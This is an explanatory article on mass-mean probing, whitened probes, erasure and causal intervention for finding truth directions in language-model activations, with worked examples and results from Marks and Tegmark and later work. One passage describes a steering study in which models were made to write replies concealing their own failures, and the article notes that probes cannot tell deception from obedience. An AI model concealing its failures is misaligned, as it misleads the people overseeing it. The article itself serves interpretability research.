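# Mass-Mean Probing and Causal Intervention: Finding and Testing Truth Directions in Language Models

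## What a truth direction is and how a probe looks for one

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. As it processes a statement, it computes long lists of numbers. A truth direction is a direction in the space of those numbers along which true and false statements separate. Mass-mean probing is one of the simplest ways to find a candidate direction. It takes the difference between the average of the numbers for a set of true statements and the average for a set of false ones. Causal intervention then tests the candidate. The experimenter shifts the numbers along that direction while the model runs and checks whether the model now treats a false statement as true.

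Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave both methods their present form in *The Geometry of Truth*. Their motive was the practical problem that a model's false output alone may not show why it is false. Models sometimes output falsehoods because they lack the right information, but sometimes they do so when other evidence suggests that they have it.

### From a sentence to an activation

To process the sentence "The city of Paris is in France.", a model first splits it into tokens, the units of text it works with. This sentence has about eight tokens, roughly one per word and one for the full stop. The model then turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model studied in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), that list has 4,096 entries.

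The vectors then pass through the model's 32 layers. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own. In most work on truth directions, an activation is the residual stream at one position after one layer. Our short sentence has eight tokens, so the 32 layers give 256 activations, and a researcher has to choose among them.

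The usual choice is the activation over the final full stop, because it can carry information from the whole claim. Inside each layer, components called attention heads copy information from the residual stream of one token to that of another. In models of this kind, they can copy only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation over "Paris" therefore cannot depend on the country that follows, and the activation over "France" is the first that could reflect whether the claim is true.

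Marks and Tegmark swapped activations in LLaMA-2-13B and found that those over a statement's last word and closing punctuation strongly affected whether the model labeled the statement true or false. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) had reported a similar result for sentiment. Removing the sentiment direction from a model's activations reduced its above-chance accuracy on film reviews by 76%, and removing it only at commas reduced it by 36%. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's activations. Punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" were among the easiest tokens to reconstruct from, and nouns were among the hardest.

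Using the full stop also helps because it is the same token in every statement, so differences between its activations must come from what precedes it. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word instead, the largest differences sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false.

Probing at the full stop is a convention, and the information stored there varies by model and subject. LLaMA-2-70B gathered information there for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on short logic puzzles and then set selected activations to zero. Full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for good performance in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek's 24,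 and none of Gemma's. Logic puzzles differ from simple statements like "The city of Paris is in France.", but the results vary enough to justify checking the position before probing a new model.

### Reading an activation with a linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, while the model itself stays fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear kind as a tool for studying what the middle layers of a network hold. To build one for truth, a researcher runs a few hundred or a few thousand labelled statements through the model, saves the activation over each full stop at a chosen layer, and subtracts the average of all the saved activations. Call the result for one statement $h$. The probe multiplies each coordinate of $h$ by a weight and adds up the products:

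$$s = w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d, \qquad p(\text{true}) = \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the score $s$ into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of zero gives a probability of one half, and the probe labels anything above that as true. Logistic regression, the standard way to choose the weights, adjusts them until the probabilities fit the known labels as closely as possible.

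The weights $w$ form a vector with as many entries as the activation, so they can be pictured as an arrow in activation space. The score measures how far along this arrow a statement lies. Poulis and colleagues call the arrow the truth direction of the layer. Mass-mean probing finds its arrow by subtracting one average from another, without any fitting, so the two arrows may point in different directions.

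The probe is kept simple because a more flexible classifier can score well by memorising its training examples, in which case its success is weak evidence about the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews Hewitt and Liang's check for this, which gives the probe random labels to see whether it learns them anyway. Non-linear probes tended to learn the random labels much more than linear ones did.

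Accuracy and AUROC measure how well a probe works. Accuracy is the share of statements the probe labels correctly; when half the statements are true, guessing gives about 50%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. If 10 were added to every score, the probe would label every statement true and its accuracy would be 50%, but the AUROC would still be 0.75 because the order would not change. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, while one near 0 means the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly but gives the false statements the higher scores.

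### What counts as truth here

In this literature, "truth" has a narrower meaning than the papers' titles suggest. Marks and Tegmark use it to mean factuality, or whether a simple declarative statement is true. For example, a truth probe only has to detect that "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false.

The Geometry of Truth distinguishes the truth of a statement from correct question answering, honesty and obedience. The text "What country is Paris in? France" answers a question correctly but has no truth value, because it is not a statement. A model that writes "I like that plan" may be insincere, but that can't be checked against a table of facts. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model replies that Paris is in Egypt, the model has obeyed and the statement is false. A good truth probe would mark that statement as false, but its score wouldn't show whether the model was deceiving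 anyone or following orders. A lie detector would therefore need more than a truth direction, though a truth direction might be one part of it.

Even within this narrow scope, truth overlaps with related ideas. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements, so nearly everything true in their data is also widely believed, and their experiments cannot distinguish truth from common belief. Poulis and colleagues extend the scope to sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", where the model has to work out an answer before it can judge the claim.

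### Where the method came from

The search for truth inside language models began without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, worried that human raters would not always be able to tell whether a model's output was correct, and so looked for a method that did not need them. Their contrast-consistent search, or CCS, takes a yes-no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It saves the activation for each version and subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions from one group and of all the "No" versions from the other, so that the answer word itself does not give the game away. Then it trains a linear probe to minimise

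$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2,$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities that the probe assigns to the two versions. The first term is small when the probabilities add up to one, as they should for a claim and its opposite. The second rules out the lazy solution of answering one half to everything.

CCS reached 71.2% accuracy averaged over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. However, CCS may find a property other than truth, because other properties also flip between a claim and its opposite. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that once CCS has removed the most prominent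 difference between the two versions, the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, returned to training on labelled sentences. They expected a model to represent whether a statement is true because this helps it predict text. For example, a text that has just said the sun orbits the Earth is likely to continue with a correction. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b, at its best layer, and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54%. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it did not yield a single direction. Despite the paper's title, it was tested on false statements, not lies. Levinstein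 and Herrmann soon found that the classifier failed on sentences containing the word "not".

The name "mass-mean" comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, to train a separate linear probe on the output of every attention head in LLaMA-7B. The most accurate probe reached 83.3%. Their main aim was to make the model answer more truthfully by shifting the outputs of selected heads, and they compared several directions for the shift. The direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for truthful ones, which they called the "mass mean shift", worked better than the direction given by the probe's weights.

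Marks and Tegmark turned that vector into a probe and studied it on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the abstract of an early version of *The Geometry of Truth*, they called mass-mean probing a novel technique that "generalizes better" than other probes. In the 2024 version, they claimed only that it generalises about as well as the others, but still claimed that it has a greater effect on the model's output.

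### The datasets of Marks and Tegmark

Much of the later work reuses or extends the statements that Marks and Tegmark wrote for their experiments. Each dataset fills in one fixed template, so its statements differ little except in the names or numbers and in whether they are true. Topic and grammar differ a lot between datasets, so a direction that separates true from false statements in all of them is less likely to reflect a quirk of one template.

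| Dataset | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. | False |
| Negated cities | The city of Baghdad is not in China. | True |
| Spanish-English translations | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. | False |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. | True |
| Larger than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | False |
| Smaller than | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. | True |
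| Conjunctions | It is the case both that the city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine and that the city of Baghdad is in China. | False |
| Disjunctions | It is the case either that the city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine or that the city of Baghdad is in China. | True |
| Likely | A market-research text that stops at "the latent demand outlook for" | Likely (no truth value) |

Marks and Tegmark tried to remove cues other than truth that a probe could learn from their datasets. For the false city statements, they drew the wrong country in proportion to how often each country appears in the true ones. Otherwise a probe might learn that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and deleted ambiguous words. The number comparisons use every ordered pair of the 45 numbers between 51 and 99 that are not multiples of ten, which makes 1,980 statements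 for each direction of comparison. In the conjunctions, each half is true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 71%, so the whole statement is true with probability one half. In the disjunctions, each half is true with probability $1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$, about 29%, which also gives the whole statement a probability of one half.

The "likely" set is a control containing 10,000 text fragments that LLaMA-13B generated. Each ends in either the model's most probable next token or its hundredth most probable, and none is a factual statement. If a probe trained on these fragments could separate true statements from false ones as well as a truth probe does, the supposed truth direction might only measure how probable a text is. The negated statements also help test this possibility, because a model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false.

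Marks and Tegmark also tested their probes on three messier collections from earlier work: claims about companies, general-knowledge facts, and statements that GPT-3 wrote and people then labelled. The last collection includes "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which is labelled true. That label is debatable, because tomatoes are a fruit in botany but a vegetable in cooking.

### Two questions

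Researchers can use a probe and a set of labelled statements to test whether truth can be read from a model's activations. High accuracy on held-out statements from the same template is some evidence that it can, but the probe could be picking up something that merely correlates with truth in that template. A harder test is whether the probe still works when the topic, the grammar or the kind of truth changes.

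A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Belinkov attributes this to how probes are made. The researcher trains the probe after the model and on a different task, so the probe's success establishes a correlation between activations and a property but doesn't take the model's own predictions into account. In an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy, he trained models on data in which some linguistic property never varied, which made it useless for the task. Probes could sometimes still recover the property from the activations. Truth could likewise be present in the activations as a by-product while the output depends on something else. To find out, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the model's verdict on the statement changes with it.

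## The mass-mean direction and how it differs from a classifier's weights

Write $\mu^+$ for the average activation of the true statements in a dataset and $\mu^-$ for the average of the false ones. The mass-mean direction is then:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

This vector points from the average activation of the false statements to the average activation of the true ones. Its length is the distance between the two averages, so adding $\theta$ to every false activation moves their average exactly onto the average of the true ones.

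To turn the direction into a classifier, Marks and Tegmark use it as the weights of a linear probe:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

This is the plain mass-mean probe. It labels a statement true when the score $\theta \cdot x$ is above zero.

A threshold of zero works only if zero lies between the two classes. Features that all the statements in a dataset share, such as a template and a full stop, can push their activations to the same side of zero, and the probe would then give every statement the same label. Marks and Tegmark therefore centre the data by subtracting the dataset's average activation. If half the statements are true, that average is the midpoint between $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, so the threshold falls halfway between the classes. Centring leaves $\theta$ unchanged because it subtracts the same vector from both class averages.

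Centring the data when applying the probe to a new dataset requires a batch of new statements to average, and about half of them should be true. If nine in ten are true, the average lies close to the true statements, and many true statements fall on the wrong side of it. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Even when the classes differ, on average, only in truth, the mass-mean direction may not be the best classifier. Marks and Tegmark illustrate this with a drawing of hypothetical data in which a second feature varies along a direction that is not perpendicular to truth. They suggest such overlaps may be typical of deep networks. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, it cannot make all their directions perpendicular to each other.

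Suppose that activations have only two coordinates and that truth lies along $t = (1, 0)$. Half the statements are true and cluster around $t$. The other half are false and cluster around $-t$. A second feature lies along $f = (0.6, 0.8)$. It could be how well known the city in the statement is. Its amount $a$ varies from statement to statement with an average of zero and a variance of 4, regardless of whether the statement is true. Finally, each coordinate has random noise with a variance of 1. An activation is then

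$$x = \pm t + a f + \text{noise},$$

and the covariance within each class, which describes how the activations spread around their own average, is

$$\Sigma = I + 4ff^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2.44 & 1.92 \\ 1.92 & 3.56 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second feature averages zero in both classes, so it cancels when we subtract one class average from the other. The mass-mean direction is $t - (-t) = (2, 0)$, which lies exactly along truth. But it is a mediocre classifier. Each class centre is 1 unit from the threshold, and statements vary around their class centre along $t$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2.44} \approx 1.56$. If the feature and the noise are normally distributed, it classifies about 74% of statements correctly.

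A false statement about a well-known city, with $a = 2$ and no noise, has the activation $(-1, 0) + 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, 1.6)$. The plain probe gives it a score of $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ and wrongly labels it true. Truth does not affect the second coordinate, so a value as high as 1.6 suggests that the second feature is high and has inflated the first coordinate too.

The whitened mass-mean probe makes use of this clue. It multiplies the mass-mean direction by the inverse of the within-class covariance:

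$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x)$$

To estimate $\Sigma$, we subtract each class's average from the activations in that class and compute the covariance of all the results. In our example, $\Sigma^{-1}\theta = (1.424, -0.768)$. The false statement now scores $1.424 \times 0.2 - 0.768 \times 1.6 \approx -0.94$, so the probe correctly labels it false.

The whitened direction tilts about 28 degrees away from $t$ and classifies about 80% of statements correctly. Here is how it compares with the mass-mean direction, and with the direction that ignores the second feature completely, when all three have length 1:

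| Direction | Angle from truth | Distance from class centre to threshold | Standard deviation of scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, (1, 0) | 0° | 1.00 | 1.56 | 74% |
| Whitened, (0.88, −0.47) | 28° | 0.88 | 1.04 | 80% |
| Perpendicular to the second feature, (0.80, −0.60) | 37° | 0.80 | 1.00 | 79% |

The whitened direction reduces the distance between the classes by 12% but reduces the spread by a third, which helps a classifier separate them. Turning the direction further, until the second feature has no influence, would reduce the distance slightly too much.

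The best classifier's direction therefore differs from the feature's own direction. In this example the whitened direction is proportional to $t - 0.48f$, or truth minus about half of the second feature. It sorts statements well, but shifting activations along it would lower the feature for how well known a city is as well as raise the one for truth. Experiments are needed to tell whether this matters for a real model's output.

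### Why logistic regression finds the whitened direction

The term "whitened" comes from another way to write the score. If $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, then $\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$ equals $(W\theta)\cdot(Wx)$, so the probe first transforms the activations with $W$ and then applies the plain mass-mean probe to the result. In the example, each class is about 2.2 times as wide along $f$ as across it. The transformation makes every direction equally noisy, so the line between the two averages gives the best classifier.

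The same vector appears in Fisher's linear discriminant, a method that dates from 1936. Fisher looked for the weights $w$ that put the class averages as far apart as possible relative to the spread within the classes. This means maximising

$$\frac{(w \cdot \theta)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}.$$

We can write $w \cdot \theta$ as the dot product of $\Sigma^{1/2}w$ and $\Sigma^{-1/2}\theta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio is at most $\theta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, and it reaches that value when $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$. The whitened mass-mean probe is therefore Fisher's discriminant, as Marks and Tegmark point out.

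Under certain conditions, logistic regression arrives at this vector too. Suppose that both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance $\Sigma$, that they are equally common, and that their averages after centring are $m$ and $-m$, so that $\theta = 2m$. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a statement with activation $x$ is true are

$$-\tfrac12(x-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-m) + \tfrac12(x+m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x+m) = 2m^\top\Sigma^{-1}x = \theta^\top\Sigma^{-1}x.$$

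The terms quadratic in $x$ cancel because the covariance is the same in both classes. The actual probability of truth is therefore $\sigma(\theta^\top\Sigma^{-1}x)$, which is the whitened probe. With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the function of the form $\sigma(w \cdot x)$ with the lowest expected loss. No function has a lower expected loss than the actual probability, so logistic regression gives $w = \Sigma^{-1}\theta$.

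Marks and Tegmark instead prove the result by whitening the data, noting that the best direction for separating two round clusters runs from one centre to the other, and transforming back. Their theorem restricts the weights to length 1, but the exact result holds only if the length can vary, because it determines how close the predicted probabilities are to 0 or 1.

Real activations meet these conditions only roughly. A probing dataset may have a few hundred statements, while each activation has thousands of coordinates, so some direction usually separates the training statements perfectly. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights then has no finite solution. Its weights keep growing, and their direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the closest true and false statements. The whitened probe uses the inverse of an estimated covariance, which doesn't exist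 when there are fewer statements than coordinates, so the researcher has to use a substitute such as the pseudoinverse. The plain mass-mean direction can still be computed because it requires only the average activations of the true and false statements.

### When to use each probe

Marks and Tegmark train each probe on a random 80% of a dataset. They use the whitened version of the mass-mean probe to classify the remaining 20% and the plain version to classify all other datasets. Their mass-mean accuracies within a dataset and across datasets therefore come from different weights.

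The reason for switching is that the covariance describes only one dataset. Suppose truth still lies along $t$ in a new dataset, but the feature that varies most now lies along $(0.6, -0.8)$ instead of $(0.6, 0.8)$. The plain probe still classifies 74% correctly. The whitened probe from the old dataset falls from 80% to 66%, because it corrects for a feature that no longer varies, and it is unusually sensitive to the new one.

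This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the plain probe always transfers better. The whitened probe would keep its advantage if the new dataset had the same covariance as the old one.

### When another feature goes along with truth

So far the second feature has been independent of truth, but in real datasets features are often correlated. For example, true statements about which country a city is in tend to pair names that often appear together in text, so a measure of how closely the two names are associated would be higher for true statements than for false ones.

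We can represent this by changing the class averages to $t + 0.5f$ and $-t - 0.5f$ and leaving the spread within each class unchanged. The averages are now $(1.3, 0.4)$ and $(-1.3, -0.4)$, and the mass-mean direction tilts about 17 degrees away from $t$, towards $f$. Subtracting one average from the other removes whatever the classes share, but it cannot separate truth from another feature that also differs between them, so the mass-mean direction gives no protection against features correlated with truth.

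The whitened direction doesn't recover truth either. It is now proportional to $t - 0.38f$, about 22 degrees away on the other side. It does classify better, with 83% accuracy compared with 76% for the plain probe. If we then test both on data in which the second feature is again independent of truth, with the same spread as before, the plain probe gets 69% and the whitened one 79%. The simpler method is therefore less robust to the misleading correlation in this example, but the outcome depends on how the correlated feature varies within each class.

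Changing the data is a more dependable remedy. If we add an equal number of statements in which the second feature is reversed, with averages $t - 0.5f$ and $-t + 0.5f$, that feature cancels and the mass-mean direction returns to $t$. This is why Marks and Tegmark combine statements about cities with their negations. The method removes only features that reverse in the added data, whether the researcher planned for them or they reverse by chance.

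### Weights and patterns

Researchers who study brain recordings had already found that a good classifier's weights can differ from a feature's direction. Reading the weights as a map of where a brain process takes place could lead a surgeon to cut in the wrong place, and Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that this misreading was common.

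Their simplest example has two measurement channels. The first picks up the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the disturbance. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. The second channel gets as large a weight as the first, though it contains none of the signal. In another example, the class averages differ only in the first channel, but the best classifier gives the second one twice as much weight. This raises the correlation between the score and the class label from 0.83 to 0.92.

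Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter and contrast them with a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal shows up in each channel. A filter has two jobs: to pick up the signal and to suppress everything else. A single weight may serve either job, so its size does not reveal whether the channel contains the signal. The pattern has a more direct interpretation. To get a pattern $a$ from the weights $w$ of a linear classifier, they multiply by the covariance of the whole dataset, $\Sigma_x$:

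$$a \propto \Sigma_x w$$

Applying this to the whitened weights $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$ recovers the mass-mean direction. For two equally common classes, $\Sigma_x = \Sigma + \tfrac14\theta\theta^\top$, so multiplying $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$ by $\Sigma_x$ gives a multiple of $\theta$. In these terms, the mass-mean direction is the pattern, which describes how the activations vary with truth, and the whitened direction is the filter used to read truth from them.

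Haufe and colleagues tested the distinction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels and 1,000 measurements each. The signal made up 10% of the data, a disturbance that partly overlapped it made up 60%, and the rest was noise. They knew the true pattern because they had built the data. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with it, and two versions that penalised large weights reached 0.65 and 0.76. Converting the weights to patterns raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. The covariance of each channel with the class label, which for two classes is proportional to the mean difference, did equally well. The weights also changed much more from one simulated dataset to the next than the patterns did.

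The conversion is still used. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity because a classifier can put weight on sources with no relevant signal in order to cancel noise.

This is a good argument for using the mean difference to find where truth shows up in activations. It does not solve the problem of correlated features, because, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge, neither patterns nor filters can disentangle signals that vary together. It also does not show how a language model's later layers read the activation, and those layers might well use something closer to a filter.

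### What must be removed to hide truth from a linear probe

A second argument for the mean difference comes from work on erasure, which here means editing activations so that no linear probe can tell true statements from false ones. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that erasure succeeds, meaning that the best linear predictor gives every statement the same score, exactly when the two classes have the same average activation. The result covers every loss function that is convex in the score, including the one that logistic regression minimises.

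If both classes have the same average activation, a linear probe cannot achieve a lower convex loss than a constant. The probe's average score on a class is its score on the class's average activation, so both classes have the same average score. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over each class is at least the loss at that score, so the probe's loss is at least that of a constant predictor that always outputs it. Conversely, if the average activations differ, moving the weights slightly away from zero along $\theta$ lowers the logistic loss, so a constant cannot be the best predictor.

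A linear edit therefore prevents linear probes from detecting truth if and only if it sends $\theta$ to zero. Marks and Tegmark conclude that a projection that removes only one dimension must remove the mass-mean direction to do this. In the first version of our example, removing $t$ leaves only the second coordinate, which averages zero in both classes, and the best probe's accuracy drops to 50%. Removing the whitened direction instead leaves a difference between the class averages, and a new probe can still reach about 58% accuracy.

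The whitened direction has a role in erasure as well. Many edits send $\theta$ to zero, and Belrose and colleagues derived the one that changes the activations least on average. For two classes and centred data, their formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\theta^\top\Sigma^{-1}x}{\theta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\theta}\,\theta.$$

The fraction is the whitened probe's rescaled score. The edit uses the whitened direction to measure how much truth an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the mass-mean direction. In our example, the average squared change is 2.40, compared with 3.44 if we set the first coordinate to zero.

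The choice can make a large difference in a real model. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA-7B. With their method, the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. With an older method, orthogonal projection, which for two classes removes the mean-difference direction, it rose to 3.24. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. They attributed the gap between the two methods to collateral damage to other useful features. An experimenter who used only the older method would have overestimated how much the model relied on parts of speech.

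The theorem does not extend to AUROC. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can be informative by that measure even when both classes have the same average. For example, suppose that a quarter of true statements score 3, the other three quarters score −1, and every false statement scores 0. Both classes average zero, but the AUROC is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Labelling statements that score below −0.5 as true would classify 87.5% correctly, although training with a convex loss would not find this rule.

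The theorem is also specific to the labels in a given dataset. If another feature is correlated with truth in that dataset, the direction that must be removed is $t + 0.5f$, a mixture of the two. So the theorem singles out the mass-mean direction but doesn't show that it represents truth alone.

### The first step of training

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, observed that a classifier trained step by step starts out in the mass-mean direction. Suppose that training begins with all the weights at zero. Every statement then has a score of zero and a predicted probability of one half, so the classifier is equally wrong about all of them. The first step of gradient descent adds up the true activations, subtracts the false ones and multiplies the result by a constant. With equal numbers of true and false statements and a learning rate of $\eta$,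 the weights after this step are

$$w = \frac{\eta}{4}(\mu^+ - \mu^-).$$

After that, statements that the classifier gets badly wrong change the weights more than those it already gets right, so the direction begins to turn. If the classes are normal with equal covariance, it ends at the whitened direction. A penalty on large weights keeps the classifier closer to its starting point, and a very strong penalty keeps it almost exactly in the mass-mean direction. This may partly explain why the penalised weights in the simulation by Haufe and colleagues were closer to the true pattern than the unpenalised ones.

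Im and Li also proved that the mean difference is the best single shift for turning negative examples into positive ones. If each false activation $h^-$ is paired with a true one $h^+$, the vector $v$ that minimises the average of $\|h^+ - h^- - v\|^2$ is the average of $h^+ - h^-$, because an average always minimises the sum of squared distances. This justifies the length of the mass-mean direction as well as its orientation. But the result is modest because it concerns distances between activations, not the model's output. The best shift on average may also be a poor one for an individual statement.

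### How far apart the directions are in practice

In the worked example, the mass-mean and whitened directions are 28 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.88. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine close to 0.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, measured the similarity in two recent models. They had each model write pairs of contrasting replies in 50 scenarios per trait. For honesty, the model either admitted or concealed a failure of its own. For compassion, it answered a distressed user either kindly or dismissively. They averaged the activations over each reply, computed the mean difference, and trained a logistic regression on the same data.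 These are the cosines between the two directions, averaged over layers:

| Trait | Model | Average cosine | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.99 | 8° |
| Compassion | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.98 | 11° |
| Honesty | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.94 | 20° |
| Honesty | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.80 | 37° |

Herbster and colleagues attribute the lower figure for honesty in Qwen to greater overlap between honest and dishonest replies. They argue that when the classes overlap more, logistic regression rotates its boundary to classify better, and it may be the better choice in such cases. The Gaussian example suggests that overlap can't fully explain the lower figure. If we move the class averages further apart along $t$ without changing the covariance, the classes overlap less but the angle stays at 28 degrees. The angle depends on whether the mean difference lines up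 with one of the main axes of spread within each class. Features that vary along directions neither parallel nor perpendicular to honesty could therefore also explain some of the gap in Qwen. If they do, the rotation that improves classification also turns the weights away from the pattern.

Two vectors can also point in similar directions but differ in length. Im and Li found this when they compared the mean difference with a classifier's weights for one behaviour, a model's willingness to accept correction. The classifier's vector was much shorter after they had scaled it in the usual way. Length matters a great deal when a researcher adds the vector to a model's activations, although it doesn't affect the labels that a centred probe assigns.

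## Truth against probability and negation in simple statements

A probe that labels 95% of city statements correctly may be detecting truth or something else that correlates with truth in those statements. The simplest alternative is the probability of the text. Inserting "not" reveals a second alternative, because it reverses a statement's truth but changes little else.

### Probability as a rival

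Language models learn by predicting text, so their activations could well carry a record of how probable a statement is. In plain affirmative statements, a probe that read only this record would look like a good truth probe. Marks and Tegmark took the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to each statement and correlated it with whether the statement is true:

| Dataset | Correlation between truth and log probability |
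|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Spanish-English translations | 0.95 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 |
| Negated translations | −0.89 |

Negation flips the sign of the correlation between truth and probability because inserting "not" often leaves the most probable ending unchanged. For example, the original LLaMA-13B's top prediction after "China is not a country in" was "Asia". In the number comparisons, truth and probability were roughly uncorrelated. LLaMA-13B assigned a higher probability to "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four", although only the second is true.

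A probe that tracks probability should therefore do well on the translations, do only slightly better than chance on the number comparisons, and get most negated statements wrong. Marks and Tegmark trained such probes to distinguish probable from improbable endings in the "likely" set, then tested them on true and false statements. The probes were accurate on the translations but did worse than chance on other datasets, especially those in which truth and probability are negatively correlated.

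This control has a weakness. The labels in the "likely" set concern only the last token of a fragment, whereas a factual statement ends in a full stop and may contain an improbable word anywhere. A direction for "the last token was improbable" could therefore fail on factual statements even if the model had another direction for the probability of the whole statement.

The truth probes themselves provide better evidence. Probability is almost no help in labelling the number comparisons, so a probe trained on them is unlikely to learn to track it. Yet probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in the two larger LLaMA-2 models. Adding the "likely" direction to activations still has a surprisingly strong effect on whether the model labels statements true or false, given how poorly that direction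 classifies them.

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a LessWrong report, checked this differently, by applying about 1,500 probes for Llama-2-13b-chat to TruthfulQA, where many of the false answers are common misconceptions and so sound likely. Of the probes that transferred well to other datasets, 94.6% measured something more than probability. In the comments, its author and Marks agreed that negated statements can separate truth from probability, but not from what people believe.

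### How well probes transfer

Marks and Tegmark's transfer experiment varied the training data, the type of probe and the size of the model. They used five training sets:

- statements about cities
- statements about cities together with their negations
- "larger than" comparisons
- "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons together
- the "likely" fragments

They trained logistic regression and mass-mean probes on these sets. They also trained CCS probes on the two sets that include opposites, because CCS requires pairs of contradictory statements. They did this for LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and tested every probe on all the true/false datasets, including the three messier collections from earlier work. For comparison, they asked the models directly, with labelled examples in the prompt, but this baseline was surprisingly weak.

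Adding opposite statements to a probe's training data improved its average accuracy on datasets left out of its training. For the city probes, most of the gain came from the negated translations, so training on statements with "not" mainly helped with other statements with "not". It may also have weakened transfer to affirmative statements. Marks wrote in the LessWrong discussion that, in the 13B model, probes trained on cities alone transferred better to the affirmative translations than those trained on cities and their negations.

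The gain from adding "smaller than" to "larger than" is more informative, because neither dataset contains "not" or looks much like the test datasets. The gain probably arises because some other feature goes with true statements in one dataset and false statements in the other. For example, a probe trained only on "larger than" might partly detect whether the first number is big, and that shortcut gives the wrong answer on "smaller than".

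Probes also transferred better in larger models. Larger models store more facts, but that alone did not guarantee that a direction learned from number comparisons would help with Spanish vocabulary.

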